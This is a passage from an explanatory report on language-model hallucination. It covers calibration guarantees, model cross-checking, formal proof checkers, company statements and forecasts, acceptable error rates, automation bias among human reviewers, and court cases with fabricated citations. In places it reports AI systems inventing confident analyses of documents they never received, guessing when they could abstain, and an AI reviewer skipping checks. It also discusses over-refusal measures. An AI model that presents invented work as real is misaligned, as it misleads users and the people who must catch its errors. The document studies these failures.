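The argument about the 100 places assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. A hospital that calibrates a system on questions about adults has no guarantee for questions about children. The guarantee can also lapse when the provider updates the model or users start asking harder questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on separate test cases in a similar way, but claims no conformal guarantee, partly because conditions may change.

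Even when the assumption holds, the error rate is an average over all cases. Suppose 80% of a law firm's questions are routine, and 5% of the filtered answers to them contain false claims. The other 20% are unusual, and 30% of the filtered answers to those contain false claims. The overall rate is the guaranteed 10%, but a client with an unusual problem faces three times that risk. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the true error rate for a particular set typically falls between about 7% and 13%.

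A guarantee also depends on the calibration cases being labelled correctly. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* studies this for systems that turn questions into database queries. A simple way to label a query is to run it and compare the results with the correct ones, but a wrong query can return the right results by luck. If experts or grading software overlook some false claims, the system will let through more errors than the guarantee allows, and its own records won't show the extra errors.

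### Checking with a second model

Another common method is to have a second model review the first one's answer. This requires at least one more model call per answer, and the second model will also reject some correct answers. The review removes fewer errors when the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose one model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and a second model reviews the answers and catches 80% of the errors it doesn't share. If the models share no errors, two remain. If five of the ten errors are misconceptions that both models learned from the same web pages, the reviewer approves those five and catches four of the others, so six remain. Adding another reviewer with the same misconceptions would only reduce this to about five.

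Models do seem to share many errors. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that models agree too often for a probe of one model to have a visible advantage over a probe of another. In the tests with missing images, models from different companies all described pictures that weren't there. Agreement between models can still be useful for checking how results were graded. Wei and colleagues had three models from different developers grade their results on CRAG, and the trained model's share of wrong answers was between 18.2% and 20.2%. The result doesn't depend much on which of the three did the grading, but the comparison wouldn't reveal a mistake that all three make.

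Giving the reviewer different information probably helps more than choosing a different model. A reviewer that reads the cited court decision can detect a false description of it even if both models learned the same misconception in training. It can still misread the decision, and it won't detect that the search returned the wrong decision.

### Mechanical checkers

In a few fields, a program can check a model's work without judgement. Lean, for example, checks each step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules of logic. If a model invents a theorem or skips a step, Lean rejects the proof and the model can try again. Hallucinations in the proof therefore use up computing time instead of producing a false result.

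The same approach works for some properties of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found. Such proofs used to take experts years. For example, verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

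A checked proof can still prove the wrong thing. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs below a set size doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the program computes the right result. Proving that a sorting program always returns an ordered list isn't enough either, because a program that always returns an empty list also meets that requirement. Lean can't check whether the formal statement captures what users need, so someone has to decide that.

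Law and medicine have mechanical checks for only small parts of the work. A program can confirm that a court case exists or that a dose is below a listed maximum, but it has no comparable check for whether the case supports an argument or the drug is right for the patient.

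## What do AI companies say about whether the problem will persist?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say that hallucination is less common in their newer models, but they still tell users to expect false answers. OpenAI denies that hallucination is inevitable, and a researcher at Google has called it solvable, though neither has said when it might be solved.

People often confuse three claims: that no model will ever be perfectly accurate, that every model must hallucinate, and that hallucination will persist in practice. A model that cannot find a private person's birthday will never get that question right, but it can say "I don't know" instead of stating something false. Hallucination may still persist in practice, because a company that could prevent an error may decide that doing so costs too much.

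### OpenAI's answer

In September 2025, OpenAI called hallucination "stubbornly hard to fully solve". It predicted that accuracy will never reach 100%, regardless of a model's size or search tools, because some real questions are unanswerable. But it rejected the claim that hallucinations are inevitable: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." It did not predict how common hallucinations would remain.

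OpenAI also argued that detecting its own limits can be easier for a small model. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little knowledge has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

In *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues wrote that hallucination results from training objectives and evaluation incentives, not "an inherent LLM deficiency". The errors they describe as unavoidable are those that pretraining produces on facts with too little support in the data. Later training can replace those errors with abstentions.

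Press coverage sometimes missed this distinction. According to a Computerworld article quoted by FlowingData, OpenAI's research had found three mathematical factors that "made hallucinations inevitable": rare facts, limits on what a model can represent, and problems too hard to compute. These factors explain why a model can't answer every question correctly, but they don't force it to give false answers.

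OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives newer evidence of improvement but does not claim to have solved the problem. On ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates on such conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. This selection may also exaggerate the improvement, because the test consists of cases that earlier models got wrong. In a separate test without a working search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit that it could not search ten times as often as Astra.

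### Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta

Google's product documents are more cautious than its researcher. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a model card from September, lists hallucinations among the "general limitations of foundation models". According to Mashable's *Google won't say how often Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucinates* (2026), the card for Gemini 2.0 Flash also listed weaknesses in causal understanding and complex deduction. Google has since stopped listing those weaknesses but still lists hallucinations.

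Cyrus Rashtchian, who works on hallucination in business software at Google Cloud, said of the problem, "I think it's something we can solve," and that users shouldn't have to take on the responsibility (Morange, 2026, *Meet the researcher fighting AI hallucinations at Google Cloud*). But Google's terms of service tell users to use discretion before relying on its AI output, and its AI search answers carry the warning "AI responses may include mistakes" (The Decoder, *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*).

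In May 2026, a Google spokesperson told Mashable that hallucination rates "have steadily fallen" as models improved. Google had not published a rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash, its new default model, so readers could not check whether that model fitted the trend. TechSpot reports an internal Google figure of 28% for Gemini 3 without search. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Pro also answered 28% of SimpleQA questions wrongly.

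On its help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, Anthropic calls hallucination a byproduct of "some of the current limitations" of generative AI. The word "current" allows that the problem may be solved, but Anthropic also tells users there not to treat Claude as their only source and to scrutinise any high-stakes advice. In its developer guide, *Reduce hallucinations*, Anthropic advises giving Claude explicit permission to say "I don't know", which it says can "drastically reduce false information". If one instruction can do that, Claude must guess more than it needs to without it.

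Anthropic's system cards show that progress can reverse between releases. In June 2026, Anthropic described hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. But in a later card covering Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that it abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Artificial Analysis found the same pattern when Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5.

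According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic defends AI despite hallucinations*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed in May 2025 that models hallucinate less often than people, though in more unexpected ways, and that hallucination does not block the path to artificial general intelligence. A fair test of the first claim would give people and models the same questions and the same freedom to abstain, since many people asked for a stranger's birthday would say they didn't know it.

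Microsoft's terms for individual users of its Copilot chatbot describe it as "for entertainment purposes only" and include the warning "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice," according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*. Microsoft has confirmed that the entertainment wording needs updating, and Office Watch says that wording does not apply to business customers. Companies write such terms to limit their liability, so the terms are poor evidence of whether their engineers expect hallucination to persist.

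Meta's position is the hardest to establish. The company did not immediately respond to questions from *The New York Times* for its November 2023 article *Chatbots may 'hallucinate' more often than many realise*. The article gave hallucination rates of around 5% for Meta's systems, 3% for OpenAI's and 27% for one of Google's.

### Why companies let models answer

OpenAI's point about unanswerable questions is sound, but it only explains why models leave some questions unanswered. It doesn't explain why they give false answers, because a model can learn to decline questions it can't answer, as GPT-5 did for almost all of the invented bacteria.

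Reducing errors often takes more computation. The consistency check in Kalai and colleagues' experiment calls the model three times for each question. Rashtchian's team uses a more elaborate version for companies that search their own databases. It splits a request into parts, searches for each one, then prompts the model again to check its work, and keeps searching until it has enough information. Every extra call costs money and makes the user wait. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reports that AI companies could do more about hallucination but are putting speed and scale first.

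Amr Awadallah, chief executive of Vectara, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* in April 2024 that a larger model that remembers more facts is also expensive to run. OpenAI's results show that GPT-6 Astra improved most over GPT-5.6 Sol at very low reasoning settings, which suggests that those settings had more errors left to remove. However, more computation doesn't always help, since Gemini 4 Carbon guesses more at high effort than at medium.

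The evidence that users dislike hearing "I don't know" is mostly indirect. Anthropic's help page links Claude's errors to its "attempt to be a helpful assistant". Companies also count excessive caution as a fault. OpenAI checks whether its models refuse harmless requests or add needless caveats, and Google DeepMind measures "unjustified refusals". Anthropic qualified its good news about Sonnet 5 with a remark about "wet blanket" responses. But the OpenAI and Google measures concern sensitive or borderline requests. A user who objects when a model refuses to answer a question about medication may not mind when it admits that it doesn't know a date.

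Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, argues that users see a refusal and complain when a model admits that a file upload failed, whereas an invented analysis of the file looks like success and leaves somebody else to check and repair the work later. Hetzscholdt doesn't measure what users prefer, but the argument is consistent with the finding that reward models score a wrong answer higher when it is stated flatly than when it expresses doubt.

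Some customers want a model to invent things. Shane Orlick, president of Jasper AI, which helps marketing firms write pitches, told O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will…*, that hallucinations are "an added bonus". Google's spokesperson also described balancing creativity and accuracy as a challenge for the whole industry. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, told Scientific American that a less calibrated model might be more factual but write formulaically, while users expect both facts and fluency. A model could still invent material for marketers without inventing court cases for lawyers, provided it can distinguish the two kinds of request.

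There is clearer evidence of competition on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues write that methods for reducing hallucination often lower accuracy, "which impedes adoption". *Google's Gemini AI launches to the public* (Liedtke and O'Brien, 2023) reports that Google claimed "a ton of progress in what's called factuality" when it launched the first Gemini in December 2023. According to Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest*, the later Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy of any model Artificial Analysis had tested, but a hallucination rate of 91%. Google had improved the model's knowledge, but the model guessed at nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro led Google DeepMind's FACTS tests, but in the search part it declined to answer less often than GPT-5, two Claude models and its own predecessor did.

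These releases show that companies will accept more guessing in a model that knows more, but not why. Companies can still choose caution despite competition. Google later released the much more cautious Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI cut Astra's hallucination rate without losing accuracy.

### Critics of the architecture and critics of the excuse

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien that language models "are designed to make things up. That's all they do". She said that when their text is correct, it is by chance. She called the problem "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". If she is right, better scoring won't be enough, and people who need reliable facts should use something else.

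The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 commentary, rejects the idea of replacing language models with a technology that doesn't hallucinate, because this would exchange a bounded engineering problem for an open-ended scientific one. That is a good practical reason to keep working on language models, but it doesn't show that the work will succeed.

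The same commentary doubts that rewarding abstention will be enough, and gives a riddle as an example. In the original riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this kid, he is my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. In an altered version the mother dies, so the surgeon is obviously the father, but models gave answers such as "the boy's other mother". They had matched the question to the original riddle and showed no sign of uncertainty. Google Cloud similarly warns that its models can be overconfident in unusual situations that are poorly represented in the training data. OpenAI's remedy, abstaining when uncertain, doesn't help when a model is confident in a wrong answer.

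Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Niranjan Krishnan, who heads AI solutions at FPT Software, told Mashable that hallucinations "can only be reduced and never eliminated". He recommended building systems that say "I don't know" when they are uncertain, and OpenAI proposes the same remedy.

Other critics worry that calling the problem inherent shifts the burden to users. Illinois Tech library's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* tells students that hallucinations are inevitable even if they become rarer, so fact-checking is now an essential step in research. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the checking to the reader. Klaudia Jaźwińska of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism told Mashable that Google owes its users more openness because not everyone who uses a search engine has chosen to get an AI answer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants disclosure like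 that on nutrition labels.

The choice of words can also obscure who is responsible. In the Scientific American opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater warn that treating a program as an agent may shift blame away from its programmers and users.

The incentive explanation can also serve as an excuse. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge called OpenAI's paper "a giant cope" and summarized it as "it's not the technology that's broken, it's the evaluations". The complaint has some merit, because OpenAI decides how to train its own models, regardless of what leaderboards reward.

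An explanation can be convenient for a company and still be true, so it is more useful to look at how hallucination rates changed between models. GPT-6 Astra's rate on AA-Omniscience was a little over half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained both models to reason with reinforcement learning. The drop suggests that much of the earlier rate came from choices OpenAI could change, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining guessing OpenAI could remove in the same way.

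### How earlier forecasts turned out

In June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in New Delhi that hallucination would be in "a much, much better place" in a year and a half to two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it. In April 2025, near the end of that period, OpenAI released o4-mini, which answered about three quarters of the SimpleQA questions wrongly. Five months later, the company published an explanation of why the problem persisted. Models have improved a great deal since then, but later than Altman predicted, and hallucination is still widely discussed.

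Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI and later of Microsoft AI, went further the same month, predicting that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025", according to Nieman Lab. Other experts discussed a bet in response. His prediction was wrong, since in late 2025 Oumi still found errors in 15% of Google's AI Overviews, and the leading model on AA-Omniscience gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Those tests use hard questions, but the error rates are still much too high to say that hallucinations have been largely eliminated.

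The pessimists predicted more accurately whether the problem would persist. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told O'Brien in 2023 that models would predict the next word inaccurately at "some rate", and they still do. Bender expected models to improve but to keep failing in obscure cases, where readers are less likely to notice. Models still have difficulty with rare facts, though they also make stable errors about famous people.

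Her claim that correct answers are correct by chance has held up less well, at least if it means that a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 4 Argon answers about half of the questions in AA-Omniscience and gets nearly all of those right. It could not choose so well which questions to answer if its correct answers were luck. In July 2023, Bill Gates predicted, without giving a date, that models "can be taught to distinguish fact from fiction". His prediction looks better than her claim, although Argon's result covers only short questions.

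Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Scientific American in 2024 that "there's no way to guarantee the factuality of what is generated". He recommended having people or programs verify what models produce. That advice has held up well, since the strongest guarantees now come from proof checkers such as Lean.

Forecasters on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, also doubted a quick solution. In November 2025, Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* stood at 8%. A month later, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?* stood at 45%. Each market's creator decides what counts as "fixed", so the probability partly reflects guesses about that person's standards. For example, people could disagree about whether the problem would be fixed by a model that never stated a falsehood but declined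 to answer half of all hard questions.

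## What error rate is acceptable when an output feeds a decision?

The acceptable error rate for a language model depends on how much harm an error does, how likely someone is to catch it in time, how long checking takes, and how often people make mistakes at the same task. A model that gets 5% of tasks wrong can be a good choice for writing a script and a bad one for legal research.

### Working out an acceptable rate

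The expected harm from a model's errors is the chance of an error, times the chance that nobody notices it, times the harm an unnoticed error does. If we measure harm in working time, we can compare the expected harm with the time the model saves.

Suppose a firm wants a script that reformats its sales records and a memo on whether past court decisions support a client's claim. A person would take 60 minutes on either task and make a serious mistake 1% of the time. A model drafts either one in 2 minutes but is wrong 5% of the time. A mistake that nobody catches takes 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, to fix.

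Checking the script by running it on records with known results takes 3 minutes and catches 95% of errors. To check the memo, a lawyer has to read the decisions and look for others the model missed, which takes 55 minutes and catches 60% of errors.

| Expected cost in minutes | Script | Legal memo |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: writing | 60 | 60 |
| By hand: uncaught mistakes | 60 | 60 |
| By hand: total | 120 | 120 |
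| With the model: drafting and checking | 5 | 57 |
| With the model: uncaught mistakes | 15 | 120 |
| With the model: total | 20 | 177 |

The model saves 100 minutes on the script and loses 57 on the memo, although its error rate and the harm from an error are the same. Using either draft unchecked would be worse still, at 302 minutes. In general, the model is worth using if its error rate is below

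(h + S/c) / u

where h is the error rate of the person it replaces, S is the time saved after checking, c is the cost of an uncaught error, and u is the share of the model's errors that the check misses. The acceptable error rate is therefore about 38% for the script and 2.6% for the memo.

As the harm from an error grows, S/c shrinks towards zero and the time saved stops mattering. The test becomes whether fewer errors get past the reviewer than a person would have made without the model. The formula also assumes that every error does the same harm, so misspelling a judge's name in a memo and inventing a ruling need separate calculations.

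*A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) gives biologists similar advice. It considers code the most favourable use because researchers can test it directly. For statistical advice central to a paper's conclusions, it recommends consulting a statistician, however reasonable the model's suggestion looks, because a biologist may be unable to recognise a mistake. The value of u therefore depends on who checks the output.

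### How much checking is worthwhile

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search for a hidden defect. Suppose a defect takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, but causes a loss of 600 minutes if missed. If the error rate is q, each early minute of checking has about a q/5 chance of finding a defect, which would save 590 minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if q is above 5/590, or about 0.85%.

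The chance that the draft still contains an unfound defect falls as checking continues, and the worker should stop when it reaches 0.85%. This takes about 12 minutes with a model that is wrong 10% of the time and about 4 minutes with one that is wrong 2% of the time. Either way, about 0.85% of drafts still contain a defect after checking, so the better model saves time but doesn't make the finished drafts more accurate. Easier checking does improve accuracy. If links to the exact source passages halved the time needed to find a defect, the share of checked drafts that still contain one would fall to about 0.42%.

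A worker who wants to skip checking needs good evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. Lijo calculates that 95% confidence requires checking 352 drafts of the same kind of task and finding no defects. Few users have such evidence. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that an American Bar Association opinion lets lawyers check less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. A lawyer who can't run such tests has to check everything or accept a significant risk. Test results also go out of date because providers keep changing their models.

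### Reports with many claims and tasks with many steps

A low error rate per claim can still mean that most long documents contain an error. If a report makes 50 independent claims and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. At 0.1% per claim, that chance is 5%. Reducing it to 1% would require an error rate of about 0.02% per claim, or one in 5,000.

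Errors are often not independent. A model that reads the wrong year's accounts will get every figure from them wrong. If all 50 claims in a report are right or wrong together, an error rate of 2% per claim means that only 2% of reports contain an error, but those reports are wrong throughout. The same rate could also mean that every report contains exactly one wrong claim. The average is one error per report however the errors are distributed. That average is a good guide to harm if each error affects a different person, but a single invented case can discredit a whole court filing.

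An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, can also build on its own mistakes. If it opens the wrong customer's file at step 2, it may do every later step correctly and still send the refund to the wrong person. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes how a wrong judgment can become embedded in an agent's later actions, evaluations and plans. A test that supplies the correct file at every step would miss this kind of error.

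Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and any error ruins the result. If errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, it fails 18% of the time. The failure rate could be higher, because models use long inputs unevenly and the input grows as the task goes on. If the error rate rose to 3% in the last ten steps, the agent would fail 33% of the time. The failure rate could also be much lower, because an agent can detect that a program has crashed and try again. If it caught and repaired 90% of its errors at each step, it would fail only 2% of the time. Counting how many whole tasks end correctly is therefore more reliable than multiplying error rates for single steps.

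### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

For the model to break even on the legal memo, the lawyer would have to catch 79% of its errors. Experiments suggest that reviewers often catch far fewer. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it independently.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors overall and only 55% of the largest ones, and they wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

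Training people to evaluate AI output critically doesn't stop its errors from affecting their decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered critical evaluation of its output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group saw the original recommendations, and the other saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

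Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI answer with sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI answers led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 correct ones. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been harder to spot.

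### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions that have a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the correct answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others.

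In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Access also raised their confidence by almost 12 percentage points, even though about half its answers were wrong.

Surrender can still be better than working alone. These figures imply that access to a chatbot would improve people's results if it was right more than about 36% of the time, assuming they behaved the same way whatever its accuracy. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", according to *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026). The experiment therefore gives no reason to avoid a good chatbot, but it shows that giving people the final say is a weak safeguard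 against its mistakes.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led pathology experts to reverse a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, compared physicians' notes with and without a chatbot's report on the patient. It found no detectable difference, and so no sign that physicians were simply copying the chatbot's assessments.

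### Are rarer errors harder to catch?

In many of these experiments, the AI was wrong about half the time by design. People reviewing a good model's output will see far fewer errors and may become less alert. The closest evidence comes from image labelling. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one of its studies, 10% of the images contained targets, and people missed more than half of them. Reading a memo is a different task, so the size of the effect may differ.

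Reviewers may also check advice less carefully after a run of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced radiologists' from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experiment had no group without the ten correct suggestions, so it can't show how much they contributed to the drop.

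If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, a better model will reduce uncaught errors by a smaller factor than it reduces total errors. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the share that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 40%. Uncaught errors then fall from 2% to 0.6% of outputs, a factor of about three rather than ten.

AI reviewers also check less when they expect few errors. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, the model checked nothing in most reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Telling the model to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. The instructions also specified what checks and errors cost, so the model was largely following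 them.

### Making review work better

Rewards and feedback make people more careful. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. But outside the laboratory, few reviewers learn immediately which errors they missed.

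Warnings can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians in which half of the AI's recommendations contained serious errors. Physicians who saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other models' judgments, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. In a writing experiment with 214 people, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that making users examine the assumptions behind an AI's plan reduced overreliance without adding to their mental load.

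AI checkers can find errors that people miss, but they often fail to notice when something has been left out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that none of them found were all omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that AI judges of medical notes were close to chance at detecting missing facts. Checking each note against a list of facts from the consultation worked better but still missed most omissions. In an earlier study they cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, which is a good reason to combine human and AI review.

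An AI checker still depends on people to act on its warnings. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in a US food-aid programme. If the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and staff correct 80% of those flagged, 64% of the detectable errors are corrected. When staff corrected only 60% of flagged errors in the simulation, 17 jurisdictions met their target with AI flags alone, and 24 met it when the flags were combined with ordinary review, which can find errors the AI didn't flag.

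### When checking costs more than the model saves

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that AI often has negligible net value for lawyers because they have a duty not to mislead the court, so the more work they give to AI, the more output they must check by hand. A practising lawyer replied in Slaw (*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, 2025) that the argument rests on no new empirical evidence, and that firms adopt AI to save time on parts of a file, which need not include legal research.

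Studies of other kinds of work have found net gains. Lijo's review of them includes a writing experiment in which people using AI took 40% less time and got 18% higher grades. Management consultants using GPT-4 were 25% faster and produced better work on tasks that suited the model.

On a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those given GPT-4 and a short introduction to it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 tasks. By Lijo's calculation, GPT-4 was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. In another study in the review, experienced software developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools.

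Review time also limits how much time a better model can save. In OpenAI's GDPval, a test based on professional work, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. If an expert reviewed every output, even a perfect model that answered instantly would make the work at most 3.7 times as fast. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5 would make the work 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast, including the time spent redoing failed attempts.

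Yuvaraj's argument is strongest where checking an answer takes nearly as long as producing it, as with the legal memo. It is weak for the script and for legal work that a lawyer can check at a glance, such as reformatting a contract. Automated checking could weaken it for legal research too, but the tools are not yet good enough. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), the best system for detecting false legal citations scored 68.8% on a measure that combines the share of errors it found with the share of its flags that were correct. Misstatements of what a case decided were the hardest errors to detect. A complete mechanical check may be impossible, because legal questions often have several defensible answers, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes.

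### Human error and the cost of refusing

People also make many mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable over half a million people a year in the United States. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 60 randomly chosen published papers about AI, and human researchers confirmed 263 of the mistakes it found, an average of more than four per paper.

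A fair comparison judges people and models by the same standard. Fox and colleagues report that 31.3% of 565 notes written by three commercial AI systems for doctors had at least one verified failure. All 98 clinician-written notes that they compared with consultation transcripts had at least one material discrepancy. This doesn't show that the AI systems are more accurate, because the two audits used different methods and a clinician may have good reason to leave something out. The kinds of error matter too. Two of the three AI systems recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, where no examination could have taken place.

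Keeping a person in charge can also reduce accuracy. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a 2026 trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians with AI weren't clearly better than AI alone. Both trials compared diagnostic performance, but a hospital would also need to know how much harm physicians' and AI's errors would do to patients.

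The case for accepting an imperfect model is strongest when people would otherwise get no help. Suppose 30% of tenants facing eviction miss a legal deadline if they get no advice, and 10% miss it if they rely on a chatbot. Withholding the chatbot because of that 10% would triple the number of tenants who miss the deadline.

But some of these tenants might otherwise have called a free advice line. If only 2% of its callers miss the deadline, the chatbot does more harm than good when more than about 71% of its users would otherwise have called. A provider therefore needs to know both how often the chatbot is wrong and what its users would do without it.

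People without a lawyer are also poorly placed to catch errors. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studied 153 descriptions on Reddit of people using AI for legal problems. Most didn't mention checking the advice, though some described checks such as asking several models or other Reddit users. People who don't check may miss nearly all errors, so a chatbot meant for people without a lawyer needs a lower error rate than the same chatbot in a law firm, unless their alternative is much worse.

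## What has happened when fabricated outputs reached courts, hospitals and governments?

By late November 2026, a public database listed 2,334 court cases involving material that AI had invented. Far fewer incidents are on record for hospitals and governments. Researchers have measured error rates in medicine but documented very few injuries, and governments have had to correct or withdraw a handful of reports. The difference is partly that opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for mistakes and anyone can look up whether a court case exists, while patients' notes are rarely checked that closely.

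### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. According to Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their limited research subscription did not give them the federal cases they needed. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations.

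Neither the airline's lawyers nor the court could find the decisions, so the court ordered the claimant's side to produce them. The lawyer responsible went back to ChatGPT and filed the text it generated as excerpts from the opinions. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the decisions after others had questioned them.

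### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the figure of 2,334, which covers dozens of countries. An entry usually means that a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated content. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

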